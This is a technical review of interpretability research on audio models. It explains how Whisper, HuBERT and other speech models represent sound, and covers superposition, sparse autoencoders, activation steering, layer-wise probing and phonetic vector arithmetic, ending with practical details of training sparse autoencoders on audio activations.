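# Finding and steering concepts inside audio models

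## Audio models, features and steering: the background

Audio models are neural networks that process speech, music and other sounds. Some transcribe speech, some answer questions about a recording, and others produce a voice or a piece of music from a written prompt. Internally, all of them represent sound as long series of number vectors. The models learn these vectors in training without anyone specifying what they represent, and interpretability research tries to work that out. Two of its methods, sparse autoencoders and steering, have recently spread from text models to audio models. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that finds recurring directions in a model's internal vectors without using labels. Steering changes the vectors while the model runs in order to change its output. The work on audio is still new. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) found only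 one earlier paper that used sparse autoencoders on audio, which was about music, and some informal analyses of one speech recogniser.

### From sound to activations

A microphone records air pressure as a series of numbers, the waveform. Many speech models use 16,000 of these numbers per second, and each one means little by itself, so a model first shortens the series. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, does this. Whisper starts with a fixed calculation. Every 10 milliseconds, it takes a 25-millisecond window of the waveform and measures the strength of the sound in each of 80 frequency bands, on a logarithmic scale. The bands follow the mel scale, which imitates human hearing by giving finer detail to low frequencies. The result is a mel spectrogram, in effect a picture of the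 sound with time on one axis and frequency on the other. Two convolution layers (learned filters that slide along the time axis) then process the spectrogram. The second layer moves two steps at a time, which leaves one vector for every 20 milliseconds. Each of these time steps is called a frame, and Whisper works on 30-second segments of 1,500 frames.

The frames then pass through a transformer, a stack of layers with the same design. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between frames, and a feed-forward step (often called the MLP), which processes each frame separately. Each step adds its result to the vector it reads, so every frame has a running sum, called the residual stream, that continues from layer to layer. An activation is the vector of numbers at one layer for one frame. In Whisper small, whose encoder has 12 layers, that vector has 768 entries, so 30 seconds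 of sound produces more than a million numbers per layer.

Half a minute of ordinary speech contains perhaps 75 words. A text model would split them into about a hundred tokens, many of them whole words, while Whisper uses about twenty frames for each word. Even a single phoneme, one of the basic sounds that tell words apart, usually spreads over several frames. Methods that treat each input position as a meaningful unit therefore suit audio less well than text.

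### Four kinds of model

An audio encoder turns sound into activations that another component uses. Whisper has an encoder and a decoder, and the decoder generates the transcript using the encoder's final activations. OpenAI trained the two together on 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts from the internet, so training favoured encoder activations that helped predict written text.

HuBERT is also an encoder, but it was trained without transcripts. Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) first sorted audio frames into 100 clusters by simple acoustic measurements. They then hid stretches of ten frames and trained the network to predict each hidden frame's cluster from the surrounding sound. For a second round, they made 500 new clusters from the network's own layer 6 activations and trained again on those. HuBERT takes the raw waveform as input and learns to shorten it into frames that are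 also 20 milliseconds long. Its BASE version has 12 transformer layers of width 768, the same as the encoder of Whisper small. The two are convenient to compare because the obvious remaining differences are their training data and training objectives.

An audio-language model is a language model that receives encoded audio along with text. Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio combines the language model Qwen-7B with an audio encoder that started as a copy of Whisper large-v3. *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a pooling layer between the two that merges neighbouring frames, so each vector that reaches the language model covers about 40 milliseconds. The full model has 8.2 billion parameters and outputs text. A concept such as a speaker's anger could be present in the encoder, the language model, or both, possibly in different forms.

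Speech synthesisers such as Alibaba's CosyVoice 3 turn text into sound. *CosyVoice 3* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model of up to 1.5 billion parameters that reads the text and produces 25 speech tokens per second, each drawn from a fixed inventory of short sound units. A smaller flow-matching model then turns the tokens into a spectrogram by starting from random noise and refining it step by step, and a vocoder turns the spectrogram into a waveform. The language model determines the coarse content and the flow-matching model adds acoustic detail, so anyone steering the system has to choose where to intervene. CosyVoice 3 also accepts written instructions about emotion, speed or dialect, and markers for laughter and breaths, so steering has to compete with these built-in controls.

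An audio codec compresses sound and rebuilds it. *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression* (Défossez, Copet and colleagues, 2022) introduced EnCodec, which turns audio with 24,000 samples per second into 75 vectors per second, each with 128 entries (*EnCodecMAE*, 2023). It replaces each vector with the nearest of 1,024 stored vectors, subtracts that stored vector from the original, and approximates the remainder using a second set of 1,024. This process repeats with up to 32 sets, and a decoder rebuilds the waveform from the chosen vectors. EnCodec was trained to produce audio that was close to the original and realistic, as scored by auxiliary networks. The training objective did not refer to words or phonemes. The encoder is built from convolutions and a recurrent network, so it has no transformer residual stream to analyse.

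None of these models is new. The *Qwen-Audio-3.0-Gen-Preview Technical Report* (2026) cites two newer Qwen systems, Qwen3-Omni and Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS. Interpretability work has continued to use older and smaller networks. *AudioSAE*, for example, analyses Whisper small (2022) and HuBERT BASE (2021) in detail.

### Why single numbers are hard to read

The obvious way to interpret an activation is to take its entries one at a time and ask what makes each of them large. In the residual stream there is little reason to expect this to work. Sadov, in *Feature Discovery in Audio Models*, repeats an argument first made about text models. Every layer reads from the stream and writes to it through matrices, so one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices to match, and leave the model's behaviour exactly as it was. Nothing in the design ties entry 17 to a concept. (Training can favour particular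 entries anyway, through quirks of the optimiser.)

The neurons inside the feed-forward step are better candidates, because a nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. Many are still polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. Sadov found a neuron in Whisper tiny whose highest values go with "j" sounds and whose negative values tend to go with "s", and occasionally with "r" or "t".

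The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis: a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Their toy model squeezes a list $x$ of $n$ concept strengths into a vector $h$ with only $m < n$ entries and tries to get the list back:

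$$h = Wx, \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction for concept $i$. Substituting the first equation into the second shows that the recovered list depends on $W^{T}W$, which *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) calls the interference matrix. Its diagonal entries measure how much each concept contributes to its own recovered value, and the other entries measure how much each concept contributes to the recovered values of other concepts.

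An example with three concepts in two dimensions shows how this can work. The directions have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart, so any two have a dot product of −1/2, and $b$ is zero. If only the first concept is present, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the recovery is perfect. If the first two concepts are both present at strength 1, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so both are recovered at half strength. Overlap therefore causes little error as long as concepts rarely occur together. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) notes that directions can all stay at right angles only while the number of represented concepts is no larger than the number of dimensions, so beyond that point some overlap is unavoidable.

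This argument is not specific to text, and many concepts in sound are also absent most of the time (sneezes, sirens, the phoneme /m/). Superposition is still a hypothesis about large networks. Elhage and colleagues thought it would probably carry over from their toy models, but were much less sure that the geometry would. The hypothesis also suits concepts that are either present or absent. Pitch and loudness are present in almost every frame and vary by degree, so it is less clear that rarely used directions are the right description of them.

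### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sums of a few directions out of a large set, one can try to recover the set. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does so by rebuilding activations under a restriction. It takes an activation $x$ with $d$ entries, computes a longer list $f$ with $m$ entries, and computes from that list an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

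Training adjusts the two matrices and the two bias vectors to make the reconstruction loss $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$ small over millions of activations, while the audio model itself stays frozen. The function $\sigma$ and any extra term in the loss keep most entries of $f$ at zero. Writing $d_j$ for column $j$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, the decoder equation becomes

$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{j} f_j\, d_j$$

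A feature is one unit $j$ together with its direction $d_j$, and $f_j$ measures how strongly the feature is active in a given frame. The ratio $m/d$ is the expansion factor. With an expansion factor of 8, an SAE on Whisper small has 8 × 768 = 6,144 features.

The restriction is the most important part of the design, because without it a network with 6,144 units could copy 768 numbers and reveal nothing. Researchers enforce it in several ways. An older method adds an L1 penalty, $\lambda \sum_j |f_j|$, to the loss. Every active feature then increases the loss in proportion to its strength, so training turns off those that contribute little to the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) that the penalty also weakens the features that ought to be strongly active. And the researcher can set the number of active features only indirectly,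 by trying different values of $\lambda$.

Gao and colleagues use TopK instead. For each activation, the SAE keeps the $k$ largest entries of $f$ and sets the rest to zero, so no penalty is necessary. The researcher chooses $k$, which is the same for every frame, although a silent frame presumably needs fewer features than one in which someone is talking over traffic.

BatchTopK, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), applies the limit on active features to the whole batch instead of to each frame. Given a batch of $n$ activations, it keeps the $n \times k$ largest entries across the batch, so $k$ is an average, and one frame can use 80 features while another uses 20. The features kept for a frame then depend on the other frames in its batch, which would be awkward in use, so after training the SAE switches to a fixed threshold and zeroes every entry below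 it. The threshold is the average over batches of the smallest entry kept. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) describes its BatchTopK models as having exactly 50 active features per frame, but that is the rule for plain TopK.

All these versions process one frame at a time, so an SAE can have a feature for the end of a word only if the audio model has already put that information into the frame's activation.

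### Steering

Steering in its basic form adds a fixed vector to an activation while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the activation at a chosen layer, $v$ is the steering vector, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change and, through its sign, the direction. The later layers continue from $h'$. The model's weights stay the same, and setting $\alpha$ to zero removes the change. In audio, steering usually applies the same change to every frame, but it can also be limited to part of a recording.

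A common choice for $v$ is a difference-of-means vector, which is the average activation over recordings that have a property minus the average over recordings that lack it. An SAE provides another choice. Raising $f_j$ by $\alpha$ changes the decoder's output by exactly $\alpha d_j$, so steering with one feature uses the same equation with $v = d_j$.

If the steered decoder output replaces the original activation, the model receives $h' = \hat{h} + \alpha d_j$, which includes the SAE's reconstruction error as well as the intended change. A fair test has to either include a run with the SAE in place and $\alpha = 0$, or add $\alpha d_j$ to the untouched activation.

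### Which steps need labels

Cunningham and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), stress that their method needs only unlabelled activations. That is true of training the SAE, but training leaves the researcher with thousands of numbered features and no indication of which one, if any, relates to laughter.

Finding the right feature to steer usually takes labels. The work on Whisper's hallucinations (text that the recogniser produces when nobody is speaking) is typical. Aparin, Popov and colleagues took an SAE trained without labels and labelled non-speech recordings by whether Whisper's internal checks misclassified them as speech. They then trained a linear classifier to predict that label from the feature values, and steered the features with the largest weights. The clips didn't need to be annotated by hand, but someone had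 to collect recordings known to contain no speech and define what counted as an error. If steering of this kind works, it does so through a combination of unsupervised features and supervised selection. Showing that the SAE contributed requires a comparison with a method that uses the same labels without an SAE, such as steering with a difference-of-means vector from the same recordings.

Many reported results mix the two in this way, which is easy to overlook because papers tend to name the whole procedure after its unsupervised part. The distinction matters most when the aim is discovery, because a labelled set can only lead to features for concepts that someone thought to label. Browsing the inputs that activate a feature most strongly needs no labels and can reveal concepts nobody expected. Automatic naming, in which another model describes those inputs, also needs no labels for the concept,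 but the describing model learned from captions and will miss whatever they left out.

"Unsupervised" can also describe how the audio model was trained. HuBERT was trained without transcripts and Whisper with them, but an SAE can be trained on either model's activations without labels.

### What successful transfer would require

The methods carry over to audio only if four conditions hold, and meeting one is weak evidence that the next holds. *AudioSAE* cites a benchmark of more than 200 SAEs on text models, in which SAEs with a better balance of sparsity and accuracy did not always do better on practical tasks.

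1. The features have to rebuild the activations, and do it with few of them active at a time. Squared error is the standard measure, but it treats all directions alike, and later layers may rely on one in which activations vary only slightly. A stricter check puts $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ and looks at the model's output; for a speech recogniser, that means the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the length of the correct transcript. Even this first condition can fail. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues tried EnCodec too and left it out of their paper because the features they obtained were not sparse enough.

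2. The features have to be stable and separate. SAE training starts from random numbers, and if a second run on the same activations gives a different set of features, the set says as much about the run as about the audio model. Separate means that a feature responds to one concept, and also that a concept does not lie scattered over hundreds of features, in which case no single one of them is much use as a handle.

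3. People have to be able to name them. In text a reader sees at a glance which words activate a feature. In audio somebody has to listen, and 20 milliseconds is too short to recognise much, so the listener judges a longer stretch around the active frame and may name something that merely happened nearby. A name based on the strongest examples may also fail to fit the weaker ones.

4. Changing a feature has to change the output as its name predicts, and leave the rest alone. A feature can track laughter perfectly while the later layers make no use of it. How well anyone can test this depends on the kind of model. Whisper produces text, so suppressing a feature for "th" may show in the transcript, while a change in the speaker's apparent mood mostly will not. HuBERT on its own produces nothing a person can inspect until someone attaches a classifier or a decoder. With a synthesiser one can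 listen to the result, and then has to decide whether a voice that sounds happier is also still the same voice saying the same words.

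## Choosing a model and a layer

An SAE learns from the activations of one layer, and it cannot find a concept that the layer does not represent. Researchers can train an SAE on every layer, but then they have thousands of features per layer to interpret. Labelled tests narrow the choice with less work. They measure how well each layer represents a property that people have already annotated in recordings, such as which phoneme someone is saying.

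### Probing layer by layer

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a labelled property from activations. The researcher runs annotated recordings through the frozen audio model, stores the activations of every layer, and trains a separate probe on each layer. The researcher then compares the probes' scores on held-out recordings across layers. A high score means only that a simple classifier can recover the property from that layer.

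Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, probed HuBERT BASE and wav2vec 2.0 BASE. The two models share a design, but wav2vec 2.0 learns by picking the correct content of a hidden stretch of sound out of a set of wrong candidates. Tanibata and colleagues trained both from scratch and saved copies along the way, from 100 training updates to a total of 650,000, so they could see when each property appeared as well as where. At the end of training, these layers gave the best scores:

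| Property | HuBERT: best layer (score) | wav2vec 2.0: best layer (score) |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch in hertz | 1 (0.89) | 1 (0.92) |
| Pitch above or below the speaker's own median | 7 (0.85) | 5 (0.86) |
| Boundary between two speech sounds | 4 (0.76) | 1 (0.79) |
| Which syllable carries the stress | 7 (0.87) | 8 (0.88) |
| Phoneme, out of 38 | 9 (0.76) | 8 (0.83) |

The score for pitch in hertz is the share of variance the probe explains. The others are F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms. Rows can be compared only by how their scores change with depth.

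The best layer matters a great deal for some properties and hardly at all for others. In HuBERT, the score for pitch in hertz falls from 0.89 in the lowest layers to 0.69 at layer 8, while every layer scores between 0.80 and 0.86 on whether the pitch is high for that speaker. The middle layers seem to keep pitch relative to the voice and lose some of its absolute value. Phonemes fall in between, with about 0.68 in HuBERT's first three layers, 0.75 in layers 7 to 10 and 0.72 in the last two. The top of wav2vec 2.0 is a poor choice for almost anything linguistic. Its last two layers drop to 0.72 and 0.69 on phonemes, and to 0.64 on stress. (The stress result is the weakest of the five, since it comes from under five minutes of speech by ten people.)

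After 100 updates, when the networks had learned almost nothing, probes already scored 0.65 to 0.68 on boundaries and about 0.74 on relative pitch, but only 0.18 on phonemes. Much of the boundary score therefore comes from the architecture and the sound itself, so an SAE feature that marks boundaries would be weak evidence that the audio model had learned anything about speech.

Training also affects which layer a property is easiest to read from. HuBERT's second round of training starts with a new network and differs from the first only in its target clusters. After 250,000 updates in each round, phonemes were easiest to read at layer 5 in the first network and at layer 9 in the second. Tanibata and colleagues ran each training once, and layer 5 beat the next-best layer by less than 0.002, so the exact best layers could easily change. The shift toward later layers looks more reliable, because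 the average phoneme score for layers 10 to 12 rose from 0.61 at the end of the first round to 0.74 at the end of the second, while layers 1 to 3 barely changed. A linear probe gave the same best layers.

### Adding and subtracting speech sounds

Probing can show that a layer contains a property without showing that the property corresponds to a direction, which SAEs and steering both assume. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption for speech sounds in *[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]*. Their approach comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen".

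The sounds [b] and [p] are both made with the lips, and [d] and [t] with the tongue just behind the teeth. In each pair, the first is voiced, meaning that the vocal folds vibrate. If voicing is a direction, the difference between [d] and [t] should also turn [p] into [b]:

$$r_{[b]} \approx r_{[d]} - r_{[t]} + r_{[p]}$$

To get a vector $r$ for one spoken sound, Choi and colleagues run the whole utterance through the model and average the activations of the frames that belong to the sound:

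$$r = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} h_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the activation at frame $t$ and $S$ is the set of frames between the sound's annotated start and end. The analogies were built with PanPhon, a library that describes each phone (a speech sound as pronounced) by 21 properties such as voicing, nasality and lip rounding. Four phones form an analogy when the first two differ in exactly the same properties as the last two. TIMIT, a set of English recordings with hand-marked phones, supplied 236 analogies, and VoxAngeles, which covers 95 other languages, supplied 468.

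The score relies on cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For each analogy, Choi and colleagues draw 1,000 random examples of the phones and average the similarity between a real [b] and the computed one. The analogy succeeds if the average falls between two reference values:

$$\overline{\cos}(r_{[b]}, r_{\text{other phone}}) \;<\; \overline{\cos}(r_{[b]},\, r_{[d]} - r_{[t]} + r_{[p]}) \;<\; \overline{\cos}(r_{[b]}, r'_{[b]})$$

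The upper value compares [b] with another recording of [b]. The confidence intervals also have to be clear of each other. The models were the 24-layer versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, a relative of HuBERT that also learns to cope with noise and has heard spontaneous speech as well as audiobooks. For comparison, the same test ran on mel spectrograms and on MFCCs, an older and more compact summary of the spectrum. The share of successful analogies was:

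| | TIMIT (English) | VoxAngeles (95 languages) |
|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 92% | 93% |
| HuBERT | 94% | 45% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 61% | 39% |
| MFCC | 19% | 19% |
| Mel spectrogram | 0% | 0% |

On TIMIT, HuBERT and WavLM did best at their last layer, while wav2vec 2.0 did best in its middle layers. WavLM's result on VoxAngeles is the most impressive, because WavLM was trained only on English, and 68% of the VoxAngeles analogies involve at least one phone that English lacks.

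The comparison with MFCCs is less clear than it looks in the table. When Choi and colleagues cut out each phone before computing the MFCCs, the success rate rose to 67% on TIMIT and 50% on VoxAngeles, which beats wav2vec 2.0 on both and HuBERT on VoxAngeles. They point out that nearly all MFCC vectors then have similarities close to 1, so the ordering depends on very small margins. The test is also lenient because [p] is already more like [b] than most phones are, so the computed vector could beat the lower reference value even if the voicing difference contributed little.

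A stricter test compares one difference with another, such as [b] minus [p] with [d] minus [t]. It leaves only 36 groups from TIMIT. The speech models still beat the spectral baselines on this test, but the best layers are in the middle. A researcher who picks the last layer because of the 94% result is therefore relying partly on the choice of metric.

The resynthesis experiment is better evidence for directions. For each of eight properties, Choi and colleagues computed a difference-of-means vector, such as the average of all voiced consonants minus the average of all unvoiced ones. They trained a vocoder to turn WavLM's last-layer activations back into sound, added a multiple of the vector to the frames of one phone, and measured the result. They did this for 3,000 utterances per property, with multiples between −5 and 5. All eight acoustic measurements changed gradually in the direction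 phonetics predicts. For example, adding the nasal vector to a [b] weakened its burst and introduced a low murmur. Adding the rounding vector to the vowel [i] lowered its resonances as rounded lips would, although English has no such vowel. The effect levelled off for some sounds that already had the property.

A vector computed from 256 examples on each side is almost identical to the one computed from the full data. But a vector computed from a single pair of phones, such as [b] and [p], has a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the full-data vector, however many recordings are used, probably because two phones often differ in several properties at once.

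These results fit a simple additive picture. Suppose that [p] is a common vector $c$ plus a lip direction, [t] is $c$ plus a tongue direction, and voicing adds the same vector $v$ to each:

$$r_{[p]} = c + l,\quad r_{[b]} = c + l + v,\quad r_{[t]} = c + g,\quad r_{[d]} = c + g + v$$

Then $r_{[d]} - r_{[t]} + r_{[p]} = c + l + v$, which is $r_{[b]}$. An SAE's decoder also outputs a constant plus a sum of scaled directions, and steering adds one more term to that sum. If voicing shifted lip sounds and tongue sounds in different directions, there would be no single voicing direction to find with an SAE or to use for steering.

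The evidence does not show whether only a few directions are active at once, which an SAE also assumes. It covers only properties of speech sounds, which may fit single directions unusually well. The vectors for nasal, sonorant and voiced consonants point in similar directions, since nasals are sonorant and sonorants are almost always voiced, so an SAE might well merge them. High and low vowels lie at opposite ends of roughly one line, and an SAE whose features cannot go negative needs two features to cover it. Because a separate vocoder produced the sound, the experiment does not show whether WavLM itself uses the directions.

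### Several speech sounds in one frame

A follow-up paper, *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (Choi, Yeo and colleagues, 2026), replaced the average over a phone with its central frame. The analogies worked about as well, and often better. A single 20-millisecond frame is therefore enough for the arithmetic, which is useful for SAEs because they process one frame at a time.

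The same frame also supports analogies about neighbouring phones. Choi and colleagues sorted central frames by whether the previous phone was voiced and took the difference of means as a vector for "the previous phone is voiced". They did the same for the next phone and for phones two steps away. In the last layer of WavLM, vectors for different positions are nearly orthogonal, so the voicing of one phone hardly interferes with the voicing of the next. The properties relate to each other in much the same way at each position. The model in effect has several copies of one phonetic description, and the copies get weaker with distance from the current phone.

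The switch from one copy to another happens at the boundaries between phones, a pattern that a fixed-length window would not produce. As a voiced phone begins, similarity to "the next phone is voiced" falls and similarity to "the current phone is voiced" rises. On average, the two curves cross at the boundary that human annotators marked.

In the word "catch", frames in the middle of the vowel already contain information about the hissing consonant that follows. An SAE could learn a feature for "a hissing consonant comes next" that is active while a listener hears only a vowel. Someone who labels it from the active frames alone would mislabel it as a vowel feature. Because frames can contain information about later sounds, one property can also appear in several features that differ in timing and are not duplicates.

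Training on hidden stretches of sound probably encourages this structure, because a model has to use the neighbouring phones to predict a missing one. Choi and colleagues compared activations for intact recordings with activations at the same frames when the sound was hidden. In HuBERT and WavLM, the two sets of activations become more similar up to the last layer. In wav2vec 2.0, the similarity peaks at an intermediate layer and then declines, which matches its weak top layers in the other tests. Whisper, which is trained on transcripts, was not tested, so it is unclear whether its frames are organised in the same way.

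Bharadwaj, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping*, turned the phonological vectors into a working tool. For each frame $r_t$ and each property $i$ with vector $v_i$, they compute

$$m_{t,i} = \frac{\gamma}{\lambda_i}\left(r_t^{\top} v_i - \alpha_i\right)$$

The constant $\alpha_i$ is the midpoint between the average projections of phones with and without the property, and $\lambda_i$ is the distance between those averages. With $\gamma = 4$, as in the paper, a typical voiced frame scores 2 for voicing and a typical unvoiced or silent frame scores about −2. The scores form a readable chart of phonetic properties over time. Sudden changes in the chart mark boundaries, and the label is the phone whose PanPhon description fits best.

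The method needs very little annotation. Accuracy stayed about the same when Bharadwaj and colleagues cut the training data from 4,620 utterances to 18, less than a minute of speech. The method was better on average than fully fine-tuned versions of WavLM at finding boundaries in unfamiliar kinds of speech (72.0 against 69.2 for the best of them, where 100 is perfect). It was much worse than the best fine-tuned model at recognising phones in English, with an error rate of 23.0 against 11.4, although giving it the correct boundaries would have more than halved its error on TIMIT. This is a demanding baseline for SAEs. If a minute of labelled speech yields usable phonetic directions, an SAE that finds the same directions after training on thousands of hours is a useful advance only if it adds something, such as concepts that PanPhon does not list.

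### Neurons for particular classes of sound

Most of this evidence comes from speech models, but in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) studied M2D, a general-purpose audio model that learns without labels by predicting hidden parts of a spectrogram. They searched the neurons in its feed-forward steps, 3,072 in each of 12 layers, for ones that respond to particular classes of sound.

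For each neuron they compute $P_c$, the share of clips in class $c$ for which the neuron's activation is above zero. They scale these shares to sum to 1 and take the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{c} \tilde{P}_c \log \tilde{P}_c, \qquad \tilde{P}_c = \frac{P_c}{\sum_{c'} P_{c'}}$$

A neuron that is active equally often for all ten genres in a music dataset has an entropy of $\log 10 \approx 2.3$, and one active for only a single genre has an entropy of 0. Kawamura and colleagues drop neurons that are rarely active, keep the 1 or 2% with the lowest entropy, and assign them to the classes for which they are active most often.

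Across eight datasets, M2D had such neurons for nearly every class, with an average of about 102 per class. A network of the same design that learned from labelled clips had about 55 per class and covered 87% of the classes. The difference between the networks is more informative than the existence of selective neurons, because a rule that keeps the lowest 1% will always keep some. Many of the neurons also respond to more than one class, which is the kind of mixture SAEs are supposed to separate. For example, the neurons for coughing in one dataset overlapped more with the neurons for dogs in another dataset than with the neurons for coughing there.

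Kawamura and colleagues then set selected neurons to zero and measured how well a classifier on top of M2D still worked. Removing 22 neurons shared by angry and happy speech lowered accuracy on those two emotions, with only minor changes elsewhere, while removing 22 random neurons had smaller, scattered effects. In the music test, they removed 26 neurons shared by classical and jazz and reported an improvement on country and pop. These neurons clearly affected the classifier, since removing random ones in that test changed nothing, but only the emotion results were what one would expect from the neurons' labels.

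### Speech, music and other sounds in Whisper and HuBERT

Kawamura and colleagues pooled all layers. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin and colleagues profiled features by depth, using SAEs for each of the 12 encoder layers of Whisper small and HuBERT BASE. They assigned a feature to speech, music or environmental sound if it was active more often there than in the other two by a set margin, which they measured in two ways. The frame-level count uses the share of frames in which the feature is active and requires a lead of at least 4 percentage points. The clip-level count uses the share of clips in which it is active at least once and requires a lead of at least 30 points.

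By the clip-level count, music accounts for the largest share of Whisper's features, roughly 20 to 28%, with a peak around layer 5. The share for speech peaks at about 13% in the middle layers, then drops to a few percent between layers 6 and 7, while its frame-level share rises from about 2% to 3.5%. Aparin and colleagues interpret this as Whisper starting to represent speech more locally at that depth. HuBERT has more speech features than Whisper by the clip-level count but fewer by the frame-level count. Few features in either model are specific to environmental sound, because most that respond to it also respond to music.

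That reading of layer 7 is plausible, but the counting rules could produce some of the same pattern. At the clip level, one stray active frame in a piece of music counts as much as a hundred active frames in a sentence, so a slightly noisy feature can lose its speech label. The frame-level rule requires a lead of 4 points, which a typical feature cannot reach. On average, only 50 of the 6,144 features are active in each frame, so a typical feature is active in under 1% of frames, and even a perfect detector for /m/ would probably fail. The large share for music may also be partly due to the SAEs' training data, about 45% of which was music.

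Searches for particular sounds give a more practical guide to choosing a layer. Aparin and colleagues looked for single features that separate one labelled sound from all others with an F1 score above 0.5. They found such features for whispering in HuBERT's layers 1 to 5. They found them for laughter in HuBERT's layers 1 to 6, but only in layers 1, 6 and 9 of Whisper. Features for sighs and sneezes appeared in layers 1 to 7 across the two models.

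### Which layer for which purpose

Early layers suit properties close to the sound itself. Pitch in hertz is easiest to read at layer 1, and HuBERT's features for whispering and laughter are all in the first half of the network. Early layers are also a reasonable choice for finding features that don't depend much on the surrounding speech, although much of what they contain may reflect the architecture and the input.

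Middle layers are the safest choice when the target concept is uncertain. They represent stress and speaker-relative pitch best, and music features are most common there in Whisper. They also represent phonemes best in wav2vec 2.0 and close to best in HuBERT BASE.

Late layers of HuBERT and WavLM work well for phonetic detail. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared four speech models layer by layer and got their best boundaries from the last layer of WavLM. However, frames in late layers also contain the most information about neighbouring phones, which makes them the easiest to misread.

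For steering, something after the chosen layer must also respond to the change, which a probe can't check. The last encoder layer can work in Whisper because the decoder uses its output, but HuBERT on its own has nothing after its last layer. *AudioSAE* gives little guidance on the best depth for steering Whisper because its main results place the intervention at the last layer and its appendix places it after layer 8.

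The labelled layer profiles of HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM are only a rough guide to Whisper and music models, since changing only the training targets moved HuBERT's best phoneme layer from 5 to 9. Probing the model itself first takes little work compared with training SAEs. Tanibata and colleagues, for example, used 4.3 hours of annotated speech for their phoneme probes.

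## Training a sparse autoencoder on audio activations

Training an SAE on audio takes the same steps as training one on text: collecting activations, normalising and shuffling them, choosing a sparsity rule and a dictionary size, training, and checking the reconstruction. The informal work on Whisper that preceded *AudioSAE* shows how little is needed to start and what tends to go wrong.

### First attempts on Whisper

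In *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* (2023), Ellena Reid trained SAEs on the residual stream of Whisper tiny, the smallest Whisper model, whose encoder has four layers. Reid searched 10,000 two-second clips for the moments when each feature was most active and amplified the sound around them so that a listener could hear what they had in common. In the last two layers, features often matched phonemes such as "r", "n", "p" and "l". Reid found no features that a listener could recognise in the first two layers, and guessed that the features there respond to frequency patterns.

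Sadov repeated the experiment in 2024 with an L1 penalty on the third layer. This SAE had only 200 features, fewer than the 384 entries of a Whisper tiny activation, and many of them responded to a group of similar sounds, such as "ch" and "sh". One was active at word boundaries, even where there was no silence. Feature 30 seemed to respond to "th", and when Sadov suppressed it in an example recording, "th" disappeared from several places in Whisper's transcript. A single recording is weak evidence, but it was an early sign that a feature could affect the output in a way that matches its label. An L1 SAE trained on the much larger Whisper large-v3 had a feature for pauses where a comma would normally go, and amplifying it 100 times filled the transcript with commas.

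When Sadov trained on AudioSet, a large collection of labelled sound clips, the runs with an L1 penalty always failed by producing NaN ("not a number") values, while the TopK runs converged. However, L1 tended to give a lower reconstruction error when it worked, and the TopK SAE for Whisper tiny had many features that never became active. Sadov did not search the settings thoroughly, so these runs don't show whether L1 or TopK is better.

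### Collecting activations

Sadov's published code, *FREUD*, runs the audio model over a dataset, saves the activations, and trains the SAE on the saved files. Users can skip the saving step to use less disk space, but training is then slower.

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin and colleagues train for 200,000 steps, each using 2,500 frames (50 seconds of audio). The total is 500 million frames, or just under 2,800 hours. At 768 entries per frame and four bytes per entry, storing all these activations would take about 1.5 terabytes of disk space for one layer of Whisper small and about 18 for all 12 layers. They instead keep a buffer of 250,000 activations (83 minutes of audio) and refill it as training proceeds.

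Each SAE in *AudioSAE* trains on 2,800 hours of audio, a figure the main text gives as the size of the corpus. The listed training datasets total more than 55,000 hours, including 50,000 from the speech collection LibriHeavy, so the mix of audio each SAE trains on depends on the sampling. A dataset's chance of selection is proportional to its number of recordings times a weight, which is 0.1 for LibriHeavy and 5 or 6 for several small collections of emotional speech and sound effects. The average batch is about 40% speech, 45% music and 15% other sounds. Aparin and colleagues also mix noise into the audio with a probability of 5% and music with a probability of 2.5%. The added sound is as loud as the original audio or up to 20 decibels quieter.

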